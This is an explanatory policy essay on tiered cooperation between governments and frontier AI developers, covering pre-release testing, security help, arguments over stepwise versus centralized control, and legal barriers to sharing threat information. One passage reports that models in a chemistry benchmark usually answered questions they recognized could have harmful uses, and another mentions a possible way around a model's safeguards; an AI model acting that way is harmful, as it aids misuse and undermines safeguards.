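# Tiered Cooperation Between Governments and Frontier AI Companies

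## What governments and frontier AI companies offer each other

In tiered cooperation, a government and an AI company take on duties toward each other that increase in steps as the company's models become more capable and more worth stealing. The companies involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In the United States, these are chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Frontier developers offer things that a government cannot easily build for itself, in exchange for things that a company cannot buy.

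Three public bodies handle much of the dealings between governments and frontier AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives its newest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that President Trump has told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that its GOV.UK entry places in the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced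 AI and tests the most powerful models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, also defends the government's most sensitive networks and runs a center that works with companies on AI security.

### What each side holds

A frontier developer's most valuable possession is its model, especially the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Before release, outsiders can study the model only if the developer gives them access. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's May 2026 announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These versions help evaluators because a public model will often refuse to assist with a cyberattack,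 and a refusal reveals little about what the model is able to do.

Companies also own most of the computing power. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, puts 74.4 percent of the world's computing power in the United States and says almost 94 percent of that share is privately owned. American companies therefore own about 70 percent of the world total. Some developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which can become a third party to the exchange. In 2026 US officials temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Public reporting cited in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that Amazon's cloud division had alerted them to a possible way around the model's safeguards.

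Companies can also give governments early knowledge of what a new model can do. The developer is usually first to learn this, and outsiders may wait some time to hear of it. Egan and colleagues recount that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published a brief summary of the model's properties three weeks later, while a fuller safety evaluation took more than a month. A government might want to hear sooner about a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which the company considered unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it to selected organizations responsible for critical software. Officials who learn of such a model in advance have time to warn hospitals and banks before it launches.

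The first thing governments can offer is intelligence about attackers. A company can see an intruder on its own network, but it cannot watch a foreign intelligence service plan the intrusion. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023 and said it would draw on foreign intelligence and help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. The center has since changed its name, but on its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA still advertises threat insights, technical talent and partnerships with industry.

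Weapons knowledge is even harder for a company to get. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs classified knowledge to grade the model's answers. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Egan and colleagues use this case to argue that companies cannot assess national security risks alone, including those in biology and cybersecurity. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of the expertise in the other two fields is in universities and private firms, and a company can hire it.

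Governments also control the vetting of personnel for security clearances. The background investigation draws on official records, some of which ordinary employers cannot see, so a developer worried about spies on its staff has a reason to want government help. A company's engineers also need clearances to read classified warnings about attacks on their systems.

Legal authority and purchasing power are blunter assets. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded leading AI companies contracts of $200 million each. A contract of that size is small for this industry, equal to less than a fifth of one percent of private American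 investment in AI in 2024, which Egan and colleagues put at $109.1 billion. Government contracts probably matter more to these companies as an endorsement, and as something the government can withdraw, than as revenue.

### Five tiers

The table sorts the possible exchanges into five tiers of cooperation, each with defined duties on both sides. The ordering is meant to aid explanation and is not an official scheme. Real agreements often mix several rows.

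| Tier | The company gives | The government gives | How easily either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Reports of incidents, misuse and new capabilities | Warnings about attackers and their methods | Easily. Either can stop talking, though neither can take back what the other already knows |
| Testing before release | Early access to models, often with reduced safeguards | Evaluators, classified test settings, findings about weaknesses | Easily on paper. A company that leaves may lose official goodwill |
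| Security help | A view of its networks, staff and defenses | Threat intelligence, personnel vetting, specialist advice | With some trouble. The company may come to depend on intelligence it cannot replace |
| Joint work | Researchers, computing power, access to models | Money, data, expert staff, secure facilities | With difficulty before a project ends, since both lose what they have put in |
| Government direction | Part of its say over release, access or use | Legal backing, protection, sometimes priority for chips or power | The government can lift a direction. The company usually cannot leave alone |

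Leaving generally has more serious consequences further down the table, but contracts are a poor guide to them. For example, in testing, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel any company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, and the center itself lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so the American side could withdraw about as easily as the companies. Yet The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. If those executives are right, a developer that exercised its right to leave would face consequences outside the agreement.

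A government that cannot compel companies to cooperate has to offer them something useful. CAISI brings in evaluators from across the government and can arrange testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The British government makes its offer more openly. In late 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's expertise to evaluate their models independently, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government had also recently put another £120 million behind the institute, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October.

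In joint work, unlike in testing, the two sides make something neither had before. A small, well-documented case is the research agreement that CAISI and Scale AI announced in February 2025, though Scale builds tests and evaluation systems and is not a frontier developer. Scale contributed the capacity to build evaluations. The government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to convene people, and it chose chemistry as the first subject. The result, DualChem, appeared in October 2026 and consists of 600 expert-written questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. These are Scale's own figures, as given to FedScoop. This first product took twenty months, and a partner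 that left after ten months would have gained very little.

Government direction is hard to call cooperation. It belongs in the table only when a company has agreed beforehand that officials may, under stated conditions, delay a release or limit who can use a model, which excludes surprise orders. According to Anthropic, the government gave no evidence or specifics when it restricted Fable 5. The company appears to have received nothing in return.

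The Cairo Review sorts the same arrangements into three stages short of nationalization. The first is visibility, which includes reporting, evaluations and security requirements, so it covers most of the top three rows of the table. The second is conditional permission, where officials have a say over risky deployments, and the third is operational integration, with classified development and priority access to hardware. The Review therefore puts official control over deployment before close joint work, while the table puts it after. Either order is defensible because the two can occur separately. A company can develop vaccines with a government and take no orders about its releases, and Anthropic received an order about a release that was unrelated to any joint project. The tiers are therefore only loosely sequential, and a company can skip one.

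### Companies, models and periods of time

An agreement also has to settle what the tier applies to, which can be a whole company. CAISI signs its agreements with developers, and some duties make sense only for a whole company. Network security is one, because a thief who gets into a company's network may reach all of its models at once. Personnel vetting is another, because the same engineers work on several models.

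A tier can also apply to a single model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model" for one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and it invites developers to give the government access to such models before release. The same developer's models below the threshold fall outside the order. This spares ordinary products the burden but leads to a dispute about every model near the threshold.

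Finally, a tier can apply for a limited time. The order's route for early access lasts 30 days, and the restriction on Fable 5 was temporary. A company might accept daily contact with officials during an attack on its systems and return to occasional reports afterward. Without an end date, a tier continues until someone decides to end it, and officials have little to gain from relaxing a precaution.

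One company can stand at different tiers for different dangers, so a single label such as "tier four company" would hide the differences. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that the government announced in October 2026, is an example of joint work in biology. The government is putting in £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Neither commitment obliges the company to do anything comparable in cybersecurity, where it might only let UK AISI test a model before release.

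Agencies within the same government can also treat a company differently. In the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, while the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department was examining Anthropic's unreleased models while the Defense Department was preparing to stop using its released ones.

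### Cooperation, regulation, procurement and ownership

The quickest way to distinguish cooperation from other forms of government influence on AI companies is to ask what happens when the company refuses. A company that refuses to cooperate loses the benefits of the exchange and perhaps some goodwill. For example, Anthropic could stop testing its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, but it would then have to work without the government's weapons experts.

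Regulation can compel companies to act without offering them anything in return. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to state emergency services and protect whistleblowers.

Through procurement, governments buy from AI companies, as in the Defense Department's $200 million contracts. A company that refuses the terms loses the sale, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the consequences can go further. A government that owns shares in a company has an owner's rights and an interest in its profits. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers. Some writers use "soft nationalization" for growing government control that stops short of ownership.

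Actual arrangements mix these categories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model documentation, safety evaluations and formal governance structures, but signing is voluntary. Several large American developers signed it in July 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is looser. The companies promised safety policies with audits and outside evaluations, and the president described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such promises may be useful, but they give the government no defined duties.

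The test of refusal is less conclusive in China. Officials can combine model registration, data rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance, so a company that declines a request in one area may need a favor in another. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it leaves Beijing with little reason to seize a developer, particularly since a takeover could drive away the engineers who make the company valuable.

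## The argument for deepening cooperation by steps

The main argument for deepening cooperation by steps is that nobody knows how dangerous future models will be, so a government should prepare for several outcomes and tighten its control only when it has evidence that it needs to. A government could instead stop at information sharing, or skip the middle tiers and start directing frontier developers now.

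Winter and Bullock (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization. By "radical optionality" they mean avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

Their essay is more about regulation than partnership. They want agencies that can write and enforce good rules, and they treat cooperation with companies mainly as a way for officials to learn. Their reasoning also applies to the tiers, except that a government relying on agreements can tighten its control only if the company agrees, either beforehand or at the time.

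### From uncertainty to preparation

The argument has five steps:

1. AI may soon become powerful enough to transform society, and nobody can say in advance what dangers it will bring.
2. Strict control now would be costly and would probably aim at the wrong things.
3. Control that starts only after a danger is obvious may fail.
4. Governments need years to build the expertise, secure channels and legal powers that good control requires.
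5. Governments should therefore build that capacity now and tighten control only on evidence.

Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that the next ten years will bring "transformative AI", which they define as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They do not defend this assumption, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the rest of their argument. Their point about uncertainty has more support. Developers may not know at first what a new model can do, and institutions tend to misjudge fast growth even when they can measure it. For example, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off, but the industry kept growing at about 25 percent a year.

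Evidence about AI risks also emerges more slowly than new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The law firm Wiggin summarizes the choice as acting quickly on limited evidence, which could inhibit innovation, or waiting for better evidence and intervening too late.

The second step of the argument draws on how early rules have fared. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training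 run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken a new bill. Federal statutes are even harder to correct, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

These examples show that early rules can miss their target, but not how often. Winter and Bullock themselves mention a success, the Montreal Protocol, in which governments limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The case against early control is also weaker for duties that do not depend on a forecast. For example, an obligation to report a stolen model would have stayed useful longer than a cost threshold.

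Late control can fail because some losses are permanent. A developer that finds an unreleased model dangerous can delay its release, but this helps only if nobody has already copied the weights. Late control can also fail because it is rushed. Winter and Bullock expect that an unprepared government, suddenly alarmed, would write harsh, badly designed rules. They compare AI with nuclear technology to argue that some oversight is unavoidable. Almost nobody would let private buyers purchase nuclear weapons on an open market, and governments would also control an AI system of similar military importance. The analogy shows that a government would eventually step in, but it is little help in deciding which tier the government should choose.

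Some estimates support the fourth step, at least for security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, use a RAND scale that runs from SL1, protection against amateur attackers, to SL5, protection against the most capable states. They estimate that an AI company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. Some of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to AI companies and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. But even if SL5 took half as long as they estimate, a government that waited until a model was worth a major state's effort to steal would be more than two years late.

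Recruiting staff also causes delay. Private pay for AI researchers can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and American government hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also point to UK AISI, which receives about ten times CAISI's funding, as a sign of what early spending can buy, although they consider even the British budget far too small.

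Most of what Winter and Bullock recommend for the present would fit in the upper three tiers. Officials would collect reports from developers, fund more testing, set voluntary security standards, and protect employees who disclose serious dangers. The burden on companies can be light. A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration and later dropped would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Auditing would demand somewhat more of companies, though Winter and Bullock still call it a fairly small burden.

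The word "radical" refers to the spending. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost any amount to improve their options, and that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be worth funding because the stakes are so high. That reasoning is risky, because anyone who describes a large enough catastrophe can use it to justify almost any program. They limit it by excluding measures that would slow innovation or do more harm than good, but it is hard to know which measures those are.

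Winter and Bullock favor if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs, for the later tightening. They would also let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, which is faster than amending a statute. This would give unelected officials power over an important industry, and Winter and Bullock concede that it creates democratic and constitutional problems.

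### The case for centralizing early

Others think this plan would leave governments too weak for too long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He expects the US government to take charge, in some form, of developing superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than humans) by 2027 or 2028, and he thinks an earlier start would be better.

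His first reason is the risk of theft. If copying an American model became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a private company probably could not prevent it alone. Protection would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring and guarded data centers, and only a government can provide much of this. His second reason is that superintelligence would be an enormously powerful weapon, which a chief executive should not command any more than the nuclear arsenal. Courts, constitutions and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies, in his view, failed the first time they were tested.

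Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing companies could slow down when safety required it, but thinks a single project with a lead over foreign rivals could use some of that lead to solve a technical problem. His most direct challenge to the stepwise approach is that an agency still moving from one agreed tier to the next would be of little use when AI is advancing quickly. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year or so in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and the situation changes every week. Officials would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run, perhaps just after learning of a theft.

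Aschenbrenner does not assume that governments are competent. After Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research money and received only $6,000. The full American bomb effort began in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, believed that slow officials had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason to start sooner, because security, the education of officials and a working merger of laboratories would all take time.

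*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the argument about lead times in more detail. It draws on twelve months of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, data center executives and AI researchers. Harris and Harris conclude that a developer cannot add security at the end, because American data centers depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance devices, new suppliers would take years to establish, and engineers cannot redesign chips quickly. If superintelligence is close, the United States might need to start building a secure data center within months.

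They apply the same logic to oversight, arguing that checks on the people in charge must exist before those people gain power, because the needs to protect a powerful model, control its behavior and restrain whoever commands it could arise in quick succession. Many of the report's sources are anonymous and parts of its text are redacted, so outsiders cannot easily assess some of its alarming claims, such as that foreign spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The point about construction times does not depend on those claims.

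Some institutions also support the idea. SCSP, a Washington policy organization, used its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* to urge "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Winter and Bullock reply that preparation is useful whichever side is right. If Aschenbrenner is correct and the government takes charge, its project will go better with trained staff, good information and flexible legal powers. This argument is persuasive for the security program and the education of officials, two of the three things Aschenbrenner wants to start early. It fails for the third, merging the laboratories, because a government cannot merge them and also wait for evidence that a merger is necessary. The main disagreement is about whether a government would still have time to merge them after that evidence appeared.

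Harris and Harris narrow the gap further. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run a national project well from day to day, so Harris and Harris expect a public-private partnership in which officials supervise. They also list measures worth taking without one. A supporter of gradual cooperation could adopt many of these measures, though a secure data center costs far more than a reporting channel, and someone would have to pay for it before knowing whether it would be useful.

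In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's predictions against the record in May 2026. Most of the predictions he examined about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on track. Most of the political ones had not: the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a government AI project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or beyond. The record weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that such a project is inevitable, but it also fits his worry that technology is moving faster than politics.

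Centralizing early would also be hard to reverse. A national project could absorb so much computing power that other companies could not train frontier models, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes as a possible ban in practice. If officials later decided the project was a mistake, there might be no strong private developer to return to.

### The case against government control

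The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, sees government involvement as the danger. It made this argument in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company and after reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in developers or part of their profits.

R Street first argues that government ownership would harm innovation. In a market, people learn which ideas work because many companies can try and fail, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. They would tend to protect existing ones, and American AI would lose the private investment and competition that had put it ahead of foreign rivals.

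The think tank is especially worried about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. It draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under pressure to protect the companies it relies on. President Carter later asked Kahn to address this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn decided that abolishing the board was the only effective remedy, and he helped dismantle it.

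The other worry is political interference. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. With a similar stake in an AI company, officials could press it to change its models' output on political topics. R Street argues that officials already try to influence speech this way, citing the Federal Communications Commission chairman's threats against broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war.

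This is mainly an argument against ownership and equity stakes. R Street accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, and its argument doesn't rule out a company reporting an attack to the government. But capture could begin well before ownership. An agency that depends on five developers for early access to models has reasons to keep them content, and it may come to see a new competitor as a nuisance. Each tier of cooperation would deepen that dependence.

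Winter and Bullock take up a related objection, that a regulator given new powers will start to see reasons to use them. They answer that the powers they recommend are modest and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new powers, but thinks companies might still prefer a competent government to an ignorant one if the public suddenly demanded action.

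The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of this answer. Winter and Bullock say the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. White House supervision would hardly have helped, since the department answers to the president. Given this risk, they sensibly leave wider emergency powers off their list, even though such powers would be useful in a real emergency. But the omission weakens their own strategy, because a government with excellent information and weak authority may recognize a danger and still be unable to act.

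A milder alternative would leave standards to private bodies. Industry experts could probably write better technical rules than officials, and faster. But if one developer ignored the rules when billions of dollars were at stake, the others could not force it to comply. The main proposals for private governance therefore keep a capable public office to license or supervise the private regulators, which governments would still have to build.

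### Binding precaution

Supporters of immediate binding rules agree that the future is uncertain, but they see this as a reason to act now. If a technology might cause a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, a government that waits for proof of the danger may not get it until the catastrophe happens. Even a small chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh a large chance of a limited benefit. On this view, developers should have to show that a system is safe. One version is a licensing system like the one for medicines, in which a company could develop only systems already shown to be safe.

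Winter and Bullock accept the logic of this objection but dispute how it applies here. They argue that if democracies restricted AI research, authoritarian states would probably continue it, so the overall risk might not fall. Delay also has risks, because advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that a worldwide treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want one should support capacity building in the meantime. That last point is tactical and does not answer the objection, because a person who expects catastrophe can welcome a better-staffed CAISI and still think the strategy reckless.

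Their replies are also stronger against a ban than against narrower duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*, for example, asks for mandatory off-switches on all advanced AI systems. Officials don't need to predict which danger will arrive to adopt such a rule, and it gives them a choice later that they would otherwise lack. If the switches were cheap and reliable, they would fit the logic of optionality quite well, and the dispute would be about whether a company should be free to refuse one.

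### Expected losses in an invented example

A simple calculation, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, helps locate these disagreements. Suppose a dangerous capability will emerge with probability 0.3. A government can choose tight control from the start, which always prevents the harm but causes a loss of 10 in every case, mainly in lost innovation. If it chooses a light touch instead, there is no loss unless the danger emerges unmanaged, which causes a loss of 40. The expected loss is 10 for tight control and 0.3 × 40 = 12 for a light touch.

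Going by steps costs 2 in every case for staff, testing and communication. If the danger emerges and the government catches it in time, tight control follows at a cost of 10. If the government misses it, the harm costs 40. With *q* as the chance of catching the danger in time, the expected loss is

2 + 0.3 × [10*q* + 40(1 − *q*)] = 14 − 9*q*.

At *q* = 0.8 this comes to 6.8, well below both alternatives. At *q* = 0.3 it is 11.3, which is worse than tight control. Steps beat tight control only when *q* exceeds about 0.44, and they beat a light touch only when it exceeds about 0.22. Below 0.22, the government pays for preparation that rarely works.

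The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Tight control | Light touch | Steps at *q* = 0.8 | Steps are cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 6.8 | *q* is above 0.44 |
| The danger has probability 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | *q* is above 0.67 |
| Unmanaged danger costs 400 | 10 | 120 | 28.4 | *q* is above 0.96 |
| Tight control costs 20 | 20 | 12 | 9.2 | *q* is above 0.33 |

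Someone who thinks in terms of catastrophe would use the third row, where the government would have to be almost certain of catching the danger. This is the best argument for precaution, and careful monitoring alone cannot answer it. Someone close to R Street's position would probably choose the second or fourth row, where a light touch easily beats tight control and steps have only a small advantage. Aschenbrenner could accept the original numbers but deny that *q* would be anywhere near 0.44.

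The example favors tight control in one respect, because it assumes that such control always works. A clumsy national project could incur the loss of 10 and still suffer the theft or accident it was meant to prevent.

The calculation so far also favors the stepwise approach by assuming that the government never tightens by mistake. In practice a test may raise a false alarm, or officials may react to public fear. Let *r* be the chance that the government tightens needlessly when no danger exists, again with a loss of 10. The harmless case has probability 0.7, so this adds 0.7 × 10 × *r*, or 7*r*, to the expected loss, which becomes 14 − 9*q* + 7*r*. At *q* = 0.8, tight control has a lower expected loss than steps once *r* passes about 0.46. In the table's second row, where danger is unlikely, an *r* of only 0.05 makes a light touch the better choice.

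The case for deepening cooperation by steps therefore depends on detection, speed and the ability to loosen. The first two determine *q*. If testers have an 80 percent chance of noticing the danger but the government then has only a 50 percent chance of acting in time, *q* is 0.4, and the government would do better with tight control from the beginning. Better tests alone would not fix this, because even perfect detection would raise *q* only to 0.5, and the expected loss from steps would still be 9.5, barely less than 10. Agreed procedures and legal authority matter as much as skilled evaluators.

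A false alarm does less harm if the government can loosen controls afterwards. Suppose that *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.6, so the government usually tightens controls even when it doesn't need to. If those controls are permanent, the expected loss is 11, which is worse than tight control from the start. If officials remove the unnecessary controls after a quarter of the period, and the loss from them falls in proportion, the expected loss drops to 7.85. A government that can remove unnecessary controls quickly can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence.

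Winter and Bullock warn against early rules partly because governments find it hard to change regulation once it is in place, but rules made later, on better evidence, could be just as hard to change. Partnerships can have the same problem. Gekker and colleagues list contracts that often run for more than twenty years among the features of successful American public-private partnerships. A long contract gives a company reason to invest in expensive security, but it could also keep both sides in an arrangement long after the danger that justified it has passed.

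## Sharing threat and risk information

Information sharing is the least burdensome of the five tiers, but many laws restrict it. Most of these laws protect something worthwhile, such as intelligence sources, customer privacy or competition between companies. They also slow the warnings that a government needs if it intends to tighten its control only in response to evidence. Two hypothetical reports, one from a company to a government and one from a government to a company, illustrate these obstacles.

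### A company reports suspicious use

Suppose a developer discovers that a group of accounts, apparently run by one organization abroad, has been asking its model how to make a virus spread more easily. At first, only the company's misuse investigators see the evidence. They have the full conversations, account names and payment records, and they need no clearance because none of it is a government secret. But the model's answers may contain technical details that fall under export controls. US rules treat the release of some controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A foreign colleague may therefore not be allowed to read the answers, even if they are the best person to assess them.

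The company's lawyers see the evidence next and decide whether to send anything. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the law can push them to withhold it, because a developer that passes on controlled findings may face civil penalties and even criminal liability. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, and once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction.

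The lawyers will also wonder what officials might do with the report. The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026, and Anthropic considered the weakness that prompted it narrow. Hersman writes that trust between officials and developers has been low since then, and a company that finds a new weakness in its own model could reasonably fear the same response.

If the lawyers approve, the company sends out a reduced version of the report. Hersman proposes that companies share patterns of suspicious behavior, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what a model can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. They would leave out proprietary information and logs that identify users. This protects customers and trade secrets, but the analysts who receive the report would know what the accounts had asked without knowing who was behind them. An investigator who wanted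 names would have to get them another way, probably through a court order.

The company also has to find the right recipient. Cyberattacks are common, and the unclassified channels for reporting them are fairly well developed. But Hersman says government and industry have no established mechanism for biological threats. The company might call someone it knows at CAISI or the FBI, and that person would have to work out who else to tell.

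Other developers need the warning too, because a group that loses its accounts with one company can open new ones with another. But competitors that share information can attract antitrust scrutiny. Lawyers would have to check the warning for information about prices or product plans, which takes time even when it contains none.

### The government warns a company

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns from a source inside a foreign weapons program that scientists there are using commercial AI models to solve a particular laboratory problem. The first version of the report is highly classified, and only officials with the right clearance and a need to know can read it. It may describe the problem in terms that only a few people could have supplied, so a leak could expose the source.

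The agency must then decide whether to share any of it with the developer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal sources or methods. It suggests that agencies could still teach companies lessons from the agencies' own experience running secure facilities. This general advice would be useful, but it would not tell the developer about the scientists.

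The usual remedy is a "tear line", which separates the full report from a version for readers with a lower clearance or none. The version below the line might leave out the foreign laboratory's name and disclose only that a state program is asking models about a certain technique, often by splitting one question among several accounts. A developer could search for that pattern without knowing the source. Hersman also wants agencies to lower the classification of reports after a set time. That would help researchers study past cases, but a warning that took a year to reach a developer might concern a model the company had already replaced.

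If even the shorter version is classified, someone at the company needs a clearance and a secure room to read it in. Vetting is slow and largely limited to US citizens, but frontier developers also employ people from other countries. Hersman considers it unrealistic to share sensitive intelligence widely within these companies. She proposes a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others when a subject requires them.

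When the cleared expert returns to work, she cannot tell her colleagues what she has read. She might ask an engineer to make the company's classifier, a program that screens prompts and answers for dangerous content, stricter about one technique. The engineer could make the change but would have trouble judging whether it worked or how many legitimate biologists it would block.

If a search of the company's logs turns up matching accounts, the company can send its own report back. This exchange helps both sides, but it could also give an agency information about Americans' conversations that it would need a court order to collect directly. Hersman suggests borrowing from the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from many agencies under formal rules for handling information about Americans.

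### Safe harbors, pooling and firewalls

Tear lines deal with secrecy but don't reduce a developer's legal risk. Hersman proposes reducing that risk with a safe harbor, a legal promise that officials will not penalize a company for information it shares in good faith. To help with the virus report, the promise would have to cover export controls as well as ordinary lawsuits. She thinks this may require Congress to act, since many existing export rules fit the AI industry poorly.

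Anonymized pooling is meant to reduce the antitrust risk by keeping companies from exchanging data directly. Each developer would send its data to a neutral body, which would remove the company names, combine the reports and return only the common patterns. Hersman cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accepted that companies can share information without breaking antitrust law if they design the arrangement well. However, anonymity will be weak because there are so few frontier developers. If a pattern involves a feature that only one company offers, everyone in the pool will know whose data it is.

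A firewall limits what officials can do with a report once they have it. Hersman wants to bar regulators and law enforcement from using shared threat data for punitive action, and to keep the body that receives the data out of policing and foreign intelligence collection. Read literally, the ban on punitive action would also protect the people who were asking about the virus. A workable firewall would have to shield the reporting company while letting officials pursue the suspects, and its rules would need to specify who can pass the report to investigators and how quickly.

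An agency's promise may also not bind other agencies. The Commerce and Defense Departments treated Anthropic very differently, so a developer has good reason to ask which parts of the government a firewall covers. A statute is a safer basis for such a promise, as long as it stays in force.

### The 2015 Act

The usual model for these protections is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In early December 2026 it was still in force, but only through December 11. People often call the law CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

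The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical traces of an attack, and "defensive measures". According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies that share this material are protected from antitrust liability and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. The public cannot obtain the material through freedom of information laws, and a company that shares it keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes. The safeguards also cover regulatory use, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes, so the Act already combines a safe harbor with a kind of firewall.

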